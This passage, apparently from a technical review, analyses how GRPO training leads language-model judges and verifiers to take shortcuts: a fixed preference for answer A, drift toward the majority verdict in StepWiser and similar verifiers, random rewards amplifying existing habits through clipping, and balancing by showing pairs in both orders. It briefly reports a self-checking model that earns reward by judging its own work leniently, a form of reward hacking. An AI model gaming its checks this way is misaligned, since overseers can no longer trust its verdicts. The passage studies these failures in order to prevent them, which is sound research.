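Slow recovery fits the earlier calculation that GRPO provides little correction once a model nearly always answers A, but it doesn't explain why some models recovered on maths and not on MMLU. They may have relearned to follow their calculations on maths questions while keeping a general preference for A. If so, more training on shuffled maths would do little for other subjects, and a developer would need shuffled examples from a wider range of tasks.

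### The perfect correlation and the missing control

The experiment shows that language models can acquire a nearly fixed position rule during reinforcement learning. It cannot show amplification, because Mishra and colleagues tested only a perfect correlation, as in the version of the coin experiment where the coin never moved. They note that weaker correlations may behave differently.

The experiments also had no supervised comparison. With A always correct, supervised training might have produced the same collapse. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and a related preference method, KTO, on synthetic tasks where a spurious feature was present at a rate of 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher rate, and no method was best on every task.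 The study did not include reinforcement learning with sampled rollouts, so the comparison most relevant here, between supervised training and reinforcement learning, is still missing.

The letter-only stage is another concern because it widens the advantage of always answering A. Many GSM8K problems take several steps of arithmetic, and a model that has to answer at once will get more of them wrong than one that can write out its work. On the biased data, always answering A earns more reward than any model that makes mistakes. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy after control training was 67%, which is 33 points below what the rule scores. If its accuracy without written reasoning were, say, 40%, the gap would be 60 points.

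The same comparison suggests that a letter-only stage could be risky even with a mild skew. If 55% of correct answers were at A, always answering A would be more accurate than a model that gets 40% by guessing, though less accurate than one that gets 67% by reasoning.

A head start gained in this way can last. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that behaves like a mixture of fixed policies, with weights w that reinforcement learning adjusts. They prove that every policy with less than the highest average reward eventually fades out. If two policies i and j share the highest reward r*, the initially more likely one gains on the other. From their equations, the ratio of the two weights changes at the rate

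$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - J)$$

where J is the current average reward. The gap stops widening once worse policies have disappeared and J reaches r*.

Suppose one policy solves the problem and the other always answers A. On the biased data, a solver that makes no mistakes scores the same as the always-A rule, so whichever is more common after the letter-only stage stays more common. If the solver makes some mistakes, the rule eventually replaces it. The larger Qwen2.5 models' resistance to the rule therefore might not survive longer training. If they solve 95% of the questions, the rule scores only five points higher and spreads about seven times more slowly than in a model that solves 67%. However, this analysis assumes that the policies themselves don't change, and a real model can also get better at maths.

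Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea by teaching Gemma 3 1B two personas. The first answered multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt had one label and refused if it had another, and the second did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on prompts with the first label made the model adopt the first persona every time. Its accuracy on prompts with the second label fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were the same. A model can lose all its accuracy in this way without losing the underlying skill, much as the biased Qwen models kept computing correct answers they did not select.

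Starting directly with the reasoning-first format would show how much the earlier stages contributed to the collapse.

### Varying the strength of the correlation

No published experiment appears to vary the strength of a position skew while training a language model with reinforcement learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied one in the corner maze described earlier, and their results by location show that the shortcut weakens gradually. As the share of contrary levels rose, the agents reached the cheese in more of its possible positions, so a partial preference can't be seen from the average return alone. The results by location come from one seed and one maze layout.

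In the closest study with a language model, *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 maths questions, with access to a web search and a Python interpreter. Some prompts included a cue, which was an instruction to put the final answer between a particular pair of tags. They varied the share of cued examples that went with search from 100% down to 50%, where the cue is uninformative. They then measured how much the cue raised the rate of pointless searches on maths questions.

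| Cued examples paired with search | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| 90% | +12.1 points | +9.0 points |
| 80% | +11.7 points | +8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | +1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | +2.1 points | +0.7 points |

Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies the correlation above a threshold. Each row is one run with one seed and 30 training steps, so the exact location of the drop means little. A model trained without any cue also searched 1.5 to 1.8 points more often when the cue was present, so the results at correlations of 70% and below are indistinguishable from no effect. Still, the result counts against the strong claim, because correlations of 60% and 70% produced no visible shortcut even without a KL penalty to restrain the model.

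How far this applies to judges depends on how easily they can tell which response in a pair is better. A model can easily tell a maths problem from a factual question, so the cue gave it no information it needed. The experiment therefore resembles training a judge on easy pairs, where the earlier calculation also predicts little use of slot. When a judge can't tell which response is better, it can earn extra reward by following a 60% skew, and the cue experiment didn't test an equivalent case.

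Skill also had the opposite effect from the one in the maths experiment. The model took up the shortcut only for search, which it was learning to use well. Its validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on maths questions, and cues tied to Python in the same way produced almost no extra Python calls. The two results are compatible because a model has to learn to search before a cue can trigger a search, whereas any model can answer A from the start, and skill only makes the letter less useful. The meaning of the cues mattered too. When Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggest programming to the factual questions, searches increased by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 for cues that suggest looking something up. Slot names like A and B are already possible verdicts, so a judge should easily connect them with its answer.

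Evidence on skewed labels comes from text classification. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that a GRPO variant without class balancing predicted the majority class too often and collapsed on MIMIC, a severely imbalanced dataset. Balancing the classes in each batch did not fully solve the problem, because groups whose rollouts all agreed still dropped out and left the training signal uneven. The version that worked drew extra examples from every class, removed the groups that agreed, and then balanced the rest. The experiments did not vary the severity of the imbalance, so they don't show how the effect grows with the skew.

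The maths experiment would be easy to adapt, but to match a judge's 55/45 split between two slots, A would have to be correct on only about 29% of the questions. With four options, putting 55% of the correct answers at A makes A nearly four times as likely as any other letter, which is comparable to a 79/21 split between two slots. The test would also have to be much larger, because with 135 items the option-A rate has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, about as large as the difference between 29% and an even 25%.

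## StepWiser and a slight excess of correct steps

The maths experiment put every correct answer at A, whereas the closest published case to a judge trained on mildly skewed labels is StepWiser, which reads a maths solution one step at a time and judges each step correct or wrong. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO and found that "correct" was the more common label in their data, under one labelling rule by only 56.5% to 43.5%. A judge trained without balancing the labels accepted more sound solutions but missed many errors that a judge trained on balanced labels caught.

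StepWiser is a pointwise judge, so it has no slots to prefer. Its shortcut is to always answer "correct", which, like always answering A, requires no reading and earns an average reward of q. The formulas for a judge that cannot read the responses therefore apply unchanged. This shortcut is harder to test for, because rearranging the prompt cannot turn a sound step into a flawed one. Instead of running a swap test, an evaluator has to compare accuracy on sound and flawed steps. A lean towards "correct" can also be justified if most steps the judge sees in use are correct, whereas a randomly assigned slot carries no information about quality.

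### Where the surplus comes from

Xiong and colleagues used no human labels for training. They took instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and taught each to divide its own solutions into steps that serve a single purpose. From the end of each step i, the model then finished the solution 16 times. The share of right final answers estimates the chance of success from that point:

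$$\hat{Q}_i = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

Here r_j is 1 if continuation j reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.

StepWiser tests three rules for turning these estimates into labels. The absolute rule calls a step correct if at least one of the 16 continuations succeeds. The ratio rule calls it correct if the estimate after the step divided by the estimate before it, Q̂_i/Q̂_{i−1}, exceeds a threshold γ. The effective-reward rule takes Q̂_i, adds a multiple of the step's effect on the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and calls the step correct if the total is above zero. With the 1.5B model, the absolute rule labeled 70.2% of steps correct, and the ratio rule with γ = 0.8 labeled 56.5% correct.

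The absolute rule is very lenient. If a mistake cuts the chance of success to 10%, there is still an 81% chance that at least one of 16 continuations succeeds and the mistake gets the label "correct". Xiong and colleagues had also kept only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so recovery was often possible. The ratio rule is stricter, but its threshold is below 1, so a step that changes nothing still passes, as does one that lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%.

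Sampling noise has the opposite effect. If the true chance of success is 50% both before and after a harmless step, and each chance is estimated from 16 continuations, the ratio of the two estimates exceeds 0.8 only about 72% of the time, so more than a quarter of such steps get the label "wrong". A judge could not predict these labels even by reading carefully. As the earlier calculation showed, a constant answer is most attractive when the content does not determine the verdict.

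### Training without balancing

The judge wrote its reasoning before its verdict and earned the usual reward if the verdict matched the label. In the standard recipe, Xiong and colleagues downsampled the majority class, discarding "correct" examples until the two classes were equal. At a skew of 70.2%, this discards about 40% of the labelled steps, which is a real loss because labelling with the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors. They then trained 7B judges without downsampling to see what it contributed.

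They tested the judges on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,500 maths solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. The score for each part of the benchmark is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on sound solutions and the accuracy on flawed ones:

$$\frac{2 \times \text{acc}_{\text{sound}} \times \text{acc}_{\text{flawed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{sound}} + \text{acc}_{\text{flawed}}}$$

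A judge that accepts every step is 100% accurate on correct steps and 0% accurate on incorrect ones, so the harmonic mean of its accuracies is zero. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026), which also covers judging reasoning steps when most are correct, uses balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of the two accuracies. A judge that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The harmonic mean penalizes a gap between the two accuracies more heavily.

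The table gives the results under the ratio rule, in percent.

| Part of ProcessBench | Sound, balanced | Sound, unbalanced | Flawed, balanced | Flawed, unbalanced | Score, balanced | Score, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.0 | 95.5 | 66.5 | 42.5 | 72.6 | 58.8 |
| MATH | 72.6 | 80.2 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 67.2 | 54.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 48.2 | 65.8 | 57.2 | 29.8 | 52.3 | 41.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 29.4 | 49.8 | 36.9 |
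| Average | 62.8 | 72.8 | 58.9 | 35.8 | 60.5 | 47.9 |

On GSM8K, the unbalanced judge accepted nearly every sound solution but caught well under half of the flawed ones. The average score fell from 60.5 to 47.9, a larger drop than other measures would show, because it is a harmonic mean and so also falls when the gap between accuracy on sound and flawed solutions widens. Balanced accuracy, for example, fell by about 6.5 points, from 60.8% to 54.3%.

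The unbalanced judge became more accurate on sound solutions and less accurate on flawed ones, which is the sign of a bias. Lower accuracy on flawed solutions would not be enough to show one. Another 7B judge, trained on balanced labels but without written reasoning, also averaged 47.9. It caught 39.8% of the flawed solutions and accepted 61.8% of the sound ones, so it had mostly become worse at finding errors. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part, the unbalanced judge missed many more errors without accepting more sound solutions, so it had probably lost some skill as well.

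The other labelling rules gave similar results. The figures are averages over the four parts of the benchmark. The first figure in each pair is with balancing, and the second is without it.

| Labelling rule | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 52.9 → 68.7 | 55.0 → 28.4 | 53.8 → 40.0 |
| Effective reward | 60.3 → 70.3 | 63.9 → 38.2 | 61.9 → 49.4 |
| Ratio | 62.8 → 72.8 | 58.9 → 35.8 | 60.5 → 47.9 |

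The scores fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points under all three rules. This is surprising if the 7B labels were similar to the 1.5B labels, because a skew of 70.2% should bias a judge much more than one of 56.5%. Either the bias depended little on the size of the skew, or the skews in the 7B data were closer together.

### From one step to a whole solution

The judge gets a sound solution right only if it accepts every step. If it accepts each sound step with probability a, independently of the others, it gets a sound solution of n steps right with probability aⁿ. For a solution of seven steps, roughly the 7B model's own average, an accuracy of 80.0% corresponds to accepting 96.9% of sound steps and an accuracy of 95.5% to accepting 99.3%, so a difference of 2.5 points per step produces a difference of 15.5 points per solution.

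Flawed solutions do not magnify the bias in this way, because the judge has to accept the steps before the first error and then reject one particular step. If the error is in step four, the GSM8K figures imply that the judge's chance of rejecting it fell from about 73% to 43%. The biased judge also gains a little by raising fewer false alarms on the first three steps. Compounding therefore explains much of the rise on sound solutions, but the missed errors come from a large change in how the judge treats a single flawed step.

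The earlier model of a judge that can partly read, which adds a constant favouring one verdict to the evidence from the content, gives a rough idea of the size of this change. The per-step rates above correspond to an increase of about 1.5 in the constant favouring "correct". If 56.5% of the labels are "correct", the best rule would raise the constant by only ln(0.565/0.435), or 0.26. An increase of 1.5 would be optimal if 82% of the labels were "correct". Noisy labels could account for part of the difference, because they weaken the evidence that content gives about the label, which makes the constant matter more by comparison.

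### How much the ablation proves

The 56.5% figure may not describe the run with the large bias. It comes from the 1.5B model at γ = 0.8, while the 7B model used γ = 0.7, and the paper doesn't report the skew for that setting. A lower threshold produces more "correct" labels. For the harmless step in the example above, the chance of that label rises from 72% to 83%. Xiong and colleagues describe the unbalanced 7B prompts as "heavily biased" towards positive examples, which doesn't fit a 56.5/43.5 split well. They also explain the failure by saying that a model can score highly by answering "correct" in most cases, but that strategy would not score very highly if only 56.5% of the steps were labeled "correct".

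StepWiser reports that online training particularly strengthens the bias and eventually leads to instability and collapse. But the paper has no matched supervised comparison, because its supervised judges gave verdicts without reasoning. The supervised 7B judge under the ratio rule accepted 53.4% of sound solutions and caught 30.6% of flawed ones. The reinforcement-learned judge did better on both, even when its labels were unbalanced.

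The unbalanced judge did not follow a fixed rule either. It still caught 35.8% of the flawed solutions under the ratio rule and 28.4% under the absolute rule, whereas a judge that always answered "correct" would catch none. If some runs later collapsed completely, these scores presumably come from an earlier checkpoint. The experiment is good evidence that an excess of one verdict can strongly bias a judge during reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that a skew as small as 56.5% is enough.

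### Four identical verdicts

Xiong and colleagues ran into a second problem that equal class sizes do not solve. In their first experiments, the judge's outputs quickly became less varied (their entropy fell), especially in the 7B model. The judge sampled four rollouts per prompt, and with only two possible verdicts, all four tended to have the same one. As derived earlier, a group with identical verdicts gives no gradient. Performance stalled after about 200 training steps.

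*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a stalled run can look healthy because the loss keeps moving. Developers could detect the problem by tracking, for each class of label, how often groups agree on the wrong verdict.

To keep the verdicts varied, Xiong and colleagues raised GRPO's upper clipping value, ε, from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. GRPO stops reinforcing a successful token once its probability exceeds 1 + ε times what it was when the rollout was sampled. With ε at 0.2, the limit for a token at 2% is 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching its limit, so the limit mainly restrains rare verdicts. If a 2% verdict reached the limit in ten successive batches, it would grow to about 12% under the old value and 24% under the new one. In their plots, the wider range kept the outputs more varied and led to higher training reward.

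A wider range helps only if the sample contains the rare verdict. Choosing prompts on which the rollouts disagree is a more direct remedy, as long as the choice preserves the class balance. In the text classification experiments mentioned earlier, *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* reports that combining this selection with class balancing reached its best performance three to five times faster than class balancing alone.

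### Other judges with a majority verdict

Most other reports concern larger imbalances. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to write a critique of a maths solution and end it with True or False. About 75% of the solutions in one training set were wrong, and the verifier quickly moved towards answering False for every solution. They had removed the KL penalty, which would have held the verifier near its starting point. Sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem. Their evidence is a plot of the verifier's predictions during training, which shows the drift but not how well the verifier could still tell right solutions from wrong ones.

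*RL Tango* (2025) describes an even more extreme case. The method alternates between training a solver and a verifier, and most of the solver's early answers are wrong. Under ordinary GRPO, the verifier "quickly collapses" to calling every answer wrong. The majority label was "wrong" in both of these studies and "correct" in StepWiser, and each judge moved towards the majority label in its data. A shared built-in preference for one verdict can't explain all three results, although the studies differ in too many other ways to replace a controlled experiment that reverses the skew.

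*RL Tango* corrects for class imbalance by multiplying each advantage by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in its class. This only halves the skew in log-odds. A 90/10 split then acts like a 75/25 split, the imbalance that drove Yang and colleagues' verifier towards False. The labels also become more even as the solver improves, which probably helps. For a 55/45 split, square-root weights would leave an effective split of about 52.5/47.5, while weights inversely proportional to the class sizes would remove the imbalance.

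The reward formula shows why equal classes work. Let a be the rate at which a verifier accepts right solutions, b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and q the share of right solutions. Its expected reward is

$$J = qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

As before, the gain from favouring one verdict regardless of the input is proportional to 2q − 1. When q is one half, this gain disappears and the reward becomes ½ + ½(a − b), which depends only on how well the verifier separates the two classes. *CoVerRL* (2026) similarly concludes that balancing makes verifier training equivalent to a form of preference optimization between right and wrong solutions.

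Several other developers balance their data as a precaution. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) uses equal classes so that the model does not rely on label frequencies instead of reasoning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) enforces equal numbers in every small batch. A model's own answers are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, so a dataset that is balanced over the whole run could still be strongly skewed at each stage. *SOPO* (2026) mentions RL4HS, a detector of made-up statements in text, whose developers had to add a class-aware correction for imbalanced rewards. These choices show that developers expect imbalance to cause trouble, but not how much trouble it causes.

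Other kinds of training are also vulnerable to class imbalance. *LaSeR* (2025) trains a model to assess its own solutions by fitting the probability of a particular final token, rather than by rewarding sampled verdicts. The model still leaned towards the majority class until its developers reweighted the loss. In *BinaryPPO*, Pandey and Jin (2026) even present reinforcement learning as the solution, because supervised classifiers often do poorly on imbalanced data. Their method learns from a fixed dataset and penalizes both wrong and uncertain predictions. They report accuracy gains of 40 to 60 points over supervised baselines. Those baselines must therefore have scored 60% or below on a two-class task, so the comparison is weak evidence about a well-tuned supervised judge.

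Overall balance can also hide a skew within subsets of the data. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a verifier with PPO on several solutions to each maths problem. For some easy problems every sampled solution was right, and for some hard ones every solution was wrong. They warn that such problems can teach a verifier to accept solutions to easy problems and reject solutions to hard ones without looking for mistakes. Balancing right and wrong solutions overall would not prevent this. With these problems removed, the verifier's accuracy on competition maths rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training. Accuracy was lower without the filter, and the gap widened as training went on.

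A pairwise judge could learn an equivalent rule if the better response usually came first in maths pairs and second in essay pairs. The slots would be balanced across the dataset, but the topic would still predict which slot held the better response. Showing every pair in both orders removes this correlation as well as the overall skew.

A judge can also collapse onto one verdict without any imbalance in its labels. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model both writes responses and checks them against a list of requirements, and its own checks supply the reward. The model can then earn more reward by checking more leniently, and without safeguards it ends up answering Yes to almost every item.

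## Random rewards and the strengthening of existing habits

In StepWiser and most of the other cases above, the labels favoured the verdict that became dominant. Reinforcement learning may also strengthen a habit that the labels do not reward. The best-known evidence comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the usual reward in maths training with increasingly uninformative ones and found that scores still rose.

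They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. Only the reward differed between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
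| Incorrect | The most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The incorrect labels may still carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them are close to the right answer and so reward reasoning that is mostly sound. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information, yet they still produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct labels.

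### The habit that grew

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no means of running the code and had to make up the output. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Under random rewards its frequency rose gradually to 95.6%. Other models used code at very different rates and with different success:

| Model before training | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
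|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The paper also gives 35.0% for the first model's accuracy without code, but 28.0% is the only figure consistent with that model's overall score. If the 7B maths model had used code more often but been no more accurate either with or without it, its score would have risen to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

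Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The two models in the table that did worse with code are more relevant to judges, because a slot preference doesn't help a judge either. Ground-truth and majority-vote rewards made both models write less code, but random rewards did not. Both already used code in over 90% of answers, so the habit had little room to grow.

### How clipping can favour the likelier verdict

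GRPO compares each rollout with its group's average, so when rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised answers are right too. The share of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work. Random rewards make the advantage independent of the output, with an average of zero, so without clipping the updates cancel on average.

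Clipping, whose upper limit Xiong and colleagues loosened for StepWiser, can upset this balance. GRPO takes several update steps on each batch of rollouts, eight in the standard setup of Shao and colleagues. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. A rewarded token stops contributing to the update once ρ rises above 1 + ε, and a penalised token stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Shao and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Beyond either limit, only updates that push ρ back still apply. Because the upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens, Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write.

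Suppose a judge answers A with probability 85% and B with probability 15% on pairs where either verdict is equally likely to earn the reward. The limits for B are 12% and 18%. The first update step either multiplies or divides the odds of B by about 1.28, with equal probability.

| First step | New probability of B | ρ for B | Updates that clipping removes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours B | 18.5% | 1.23 | Rewards for B |
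| Favours A | 12.1% | 0.81 | None |

In the first row only the penalties for B remain, so the second step lowers the probability of B on average. In the second row the next step averages zero. Over many batches B therefore becomes less likely, although the reward never favoured A. A judge that starts at 50% has symmetrical limits and does not drift this way.

The drift is weaker than the upper limit alone suggests, because a judge with two verdicts can't raise A without lowering B. Once B falls below 12%, clipping removes the penalties for B, and the remaining updates push it back up. Some drift toward A remains only because B reaches its upper limit after a smaller log-odds change (0.22) than its lower limit (0.26). If the first steps were large enough to cross both limits, the resulting corrections would largely cancel. With the upper value of 0.28 that StepWiser used, B reaches its lower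 limit first, and the drift in this example favours B.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the upper clipping limit makes outputs less varied and the lower limit makes them more varied. With random rewards, clipped training made outputs less varied overall across many model families.

To test the mechanism, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They either switched it off in the code or changed one of two batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts received only one update and ρ stayed at 1. Random rewards raised both accuracy and code use with clipping, but accuracy showed no meaningful improvement without it, on average over several seeds. However, switching clipping off in the code made the runs erratic, and some still reached high scores. The two batch-size changes also cut the number of updates to an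 eighth, so those runs had less opportunity to drift for any reason.

### Objections to the clipping account

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that all policies are equally good under a random reward, so the true policy gradient is zero on average and the training curve averaged over seeds should be flat. On maths problems with the same Qwen model, the curves stayed flat for RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the gradient closely. The curves changed a lot for GRPO and PPO, which use clipping, and GRPO improved accuracy with one seed and reduced it with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to heuristics such as clipping and normalization, and warn against treating gains from random rewards as evidence about reasoning.

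They also built a choice between two options with equal average rewards. A plain policy gradient showed no preference, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option the starting model had been more likely to choose. A judge faces almost the same situation on unreadable pairs with evenly split labels. This is the closest evidence that such a judge's slot preference could grow, though it comes from a toy problem with no language model.

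In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the cause of the accuracy gains. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the unclipped update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

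That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the sizes of updates and ignores their direction. Random updates partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the sum of updates in a consistent direction grows in proportion to the number of steps. Consistent updates one seventeenth as large would match the random sum after about 300 steps. The conflicting training runs are the more serious problem for Shao and colleagues.

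The two groups largely agree about variety, however. Chen and colleagues found that outputs became steadily less varied with clipping and more varied without it. They dispute that this concentration improves maths, but it matters for a judge whether or not it does.

Random rewards can also concentrate verdicts without clipping. For a model with two options, Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards reduce variety on average if the likelier option has a probability below 82.4% and increase it above that. A judge at 85%, like the Mistral judge described earlier, would be slightly above this threshold, so its variety would increase on average. Less variety doesn't necessarily mean that the judge's original preference has strengthened, because an evenly balanced judge could drift towards A in one run and B in the next.

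Other critics question what the maths scores measured. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random ones left it near its starting level or gave small, unstable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation, since the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was held after the models' release.

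Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that Shao and colleagues, among others, understated their models' starting accuracy. The Qwen model's score depends heavily on the prompt. With placeholder Latin in front of each question, the model solved 68.8% of MATH-500 before any training, close to the 70.8% it reached after training with random rewards.

These two objections weaken claims about reasoning much more than they weaken the idea that training strengthens existing habits. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve memorized answers more readily, which would itself be an example of strengthening an existing tendency. Contamination of the test questions does not explain why code use rose from 65% to over 90%.

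### The dispute in 2026

The first version of Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* called the clipping explanation a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision states more firmly that clipping bias "can amplify high-prior behaviors learned during pretraining".

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that neither clipping nor contamination is a full explanation. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after a stage with more task-focused data had begun. In 16 paired runs, they trained both checkpoints on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic.

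| Source of the rollouts | Learner | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The same updates helped the later checkpoint more, so the starting model affects the result even when the training data and rewards are fixed. The gains were also uneven across runs, which the averages don't show. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points and accounts for nearly all of the average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

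In another experiment, random tokens replaced the questions. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised a later OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The prompt has to elicit a behaviour before random rewards can reinforce it, and a judge's prompt elicits a choice between A and B every time.

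As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### A biased judge on balanced data

These results suggest, but do not show, that GRPO could strengthen a judge's slot preference on evenly split labels. In the earlier calculation, such labels left the preference unchanged on unreadable pairs, but that calculation did not include clipping. If clipping adds a small push towards the more likely verdict, the average reward on those pairs does not counteract it.

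When the judge can tell which response is better, choosing by position earns less reward than choosing by quality. This difference should usually outweigh the tendency of random rewards to strengthen an existing position preference. That strengthening is therefore most plausible when rewards are close to noise, for example because the two responses are nearly equal in quality or because annotators often disagree. At least one judge's position preference shrank during training on balanced data, as the next section describes.

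A judge's learning would also slow down sooner than the maths models' did. Shao and colleagues decided each rollout's reward by coin toss, so even 16 identical answers could receive different rewards and produce an update. A judge gets no update from a group of identical verdicts, so the updates that strengthen its habit also fade as it approaches certainty.

Majority-vote labels would be much more dangerous. If a judge picks slot A 85% of the time on pairs it can't read, A will almost certainly win a vote among 64 of its verdicts. The judge's preference would then give nearly every unreadable pair the training label A, even if the better responses were evenly split between the slots.

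An experimenter could test for this effect on balanced data by training judges that lean towards A and judges that lean towards B on the same evenly split pairs with coin-toss labels. If training strengthens existing habits, each group should move further towards the slot it already favours. A shared move towards A would suggest some other cause. Repeating the runs without clipping, for the same number of updates, would test whether clipping is responsible. Raising only the upper clipping limit should weaken or reverse the drift.

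The experimenter should record the log-odds of A on evenly split test pairs throughout training and report every seed, since one outlier can dominate an average. Repeating the training with correct labels on readable pairs would show how much real signal is needed to stop the drift. *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a routine control in reinforcement learning research, and a judge would only need a swap test added at the end.

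## Writing-Zero and J1, trained on both orders of each pair

Oertell and colleagues' toy problem suggests that GRPO can strengthen a judge's slot preference even when its labels favour neither slot. Two teams have trained real pairwise judges on balanced labels by including every pair in both orders. One team tracked its judge's average slot preference during training and found that it shrank.

Showing each pair in both orders puts the better response first exactly half the time, a skew of 0.5. This balances the positions without losing any data, whereas StepWiser balanced its verdicts by discarding surplus "correct" steps.

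### Writing-Zero's judge

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of creative writing, mostly in Chinese, and then used its verdicts as the reward for training a writing model. The judge started as Qwen3-32B-Base. It reads a request and two responses, writes criteria, criticizes both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The response with the higher score wins.

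Training began with a cold start, a short supervised phase that teaches the format. Jia and colleagues took 1,000 pairs, showed each to Claude-3.5-Sonnet in both orders, and collected its reasoning and scores. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept a pair only if Claude picked the better response in both orders, which left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples with one in each order.

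If Claude, as the judge, gave one verdict per prompt and no ties, these figures imply that it was right in both orders on about half of the pairs. To reach an average of 60%, it must also have picked the first slot in both orders on at least 20% of the pairs.

The filter removed Claude's bias toward the first response from the examples, since each surviving pair appears once with the better response first and once with it second. The judge trained on them still gave the second response the higher score too often, which a skew in the labels can't explain. Qwen may already have preferred the second response, or the short training phase may have produced the bias by accident, as probably happened in Kirin's evaluator.

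Jia and colleagues then trained the judge with GRPO. The judge earned +1 for scoring the better response higher, −1 for scoring it lower and 0 for a tie. During this training, the share of verdicts for the first response gradually approached 50%.

The earlier calculation predicts this if the judge could tell which response was preferred in many of the pairs, because a slot preference lowers its reward on those. Jia and colleagues had used another reward model to narrow about 30,000 writing pairs to 10,000, selecting those with a high-scoring preferred response and a large gap between the two scores. That should have made the preferred response easier to identify.

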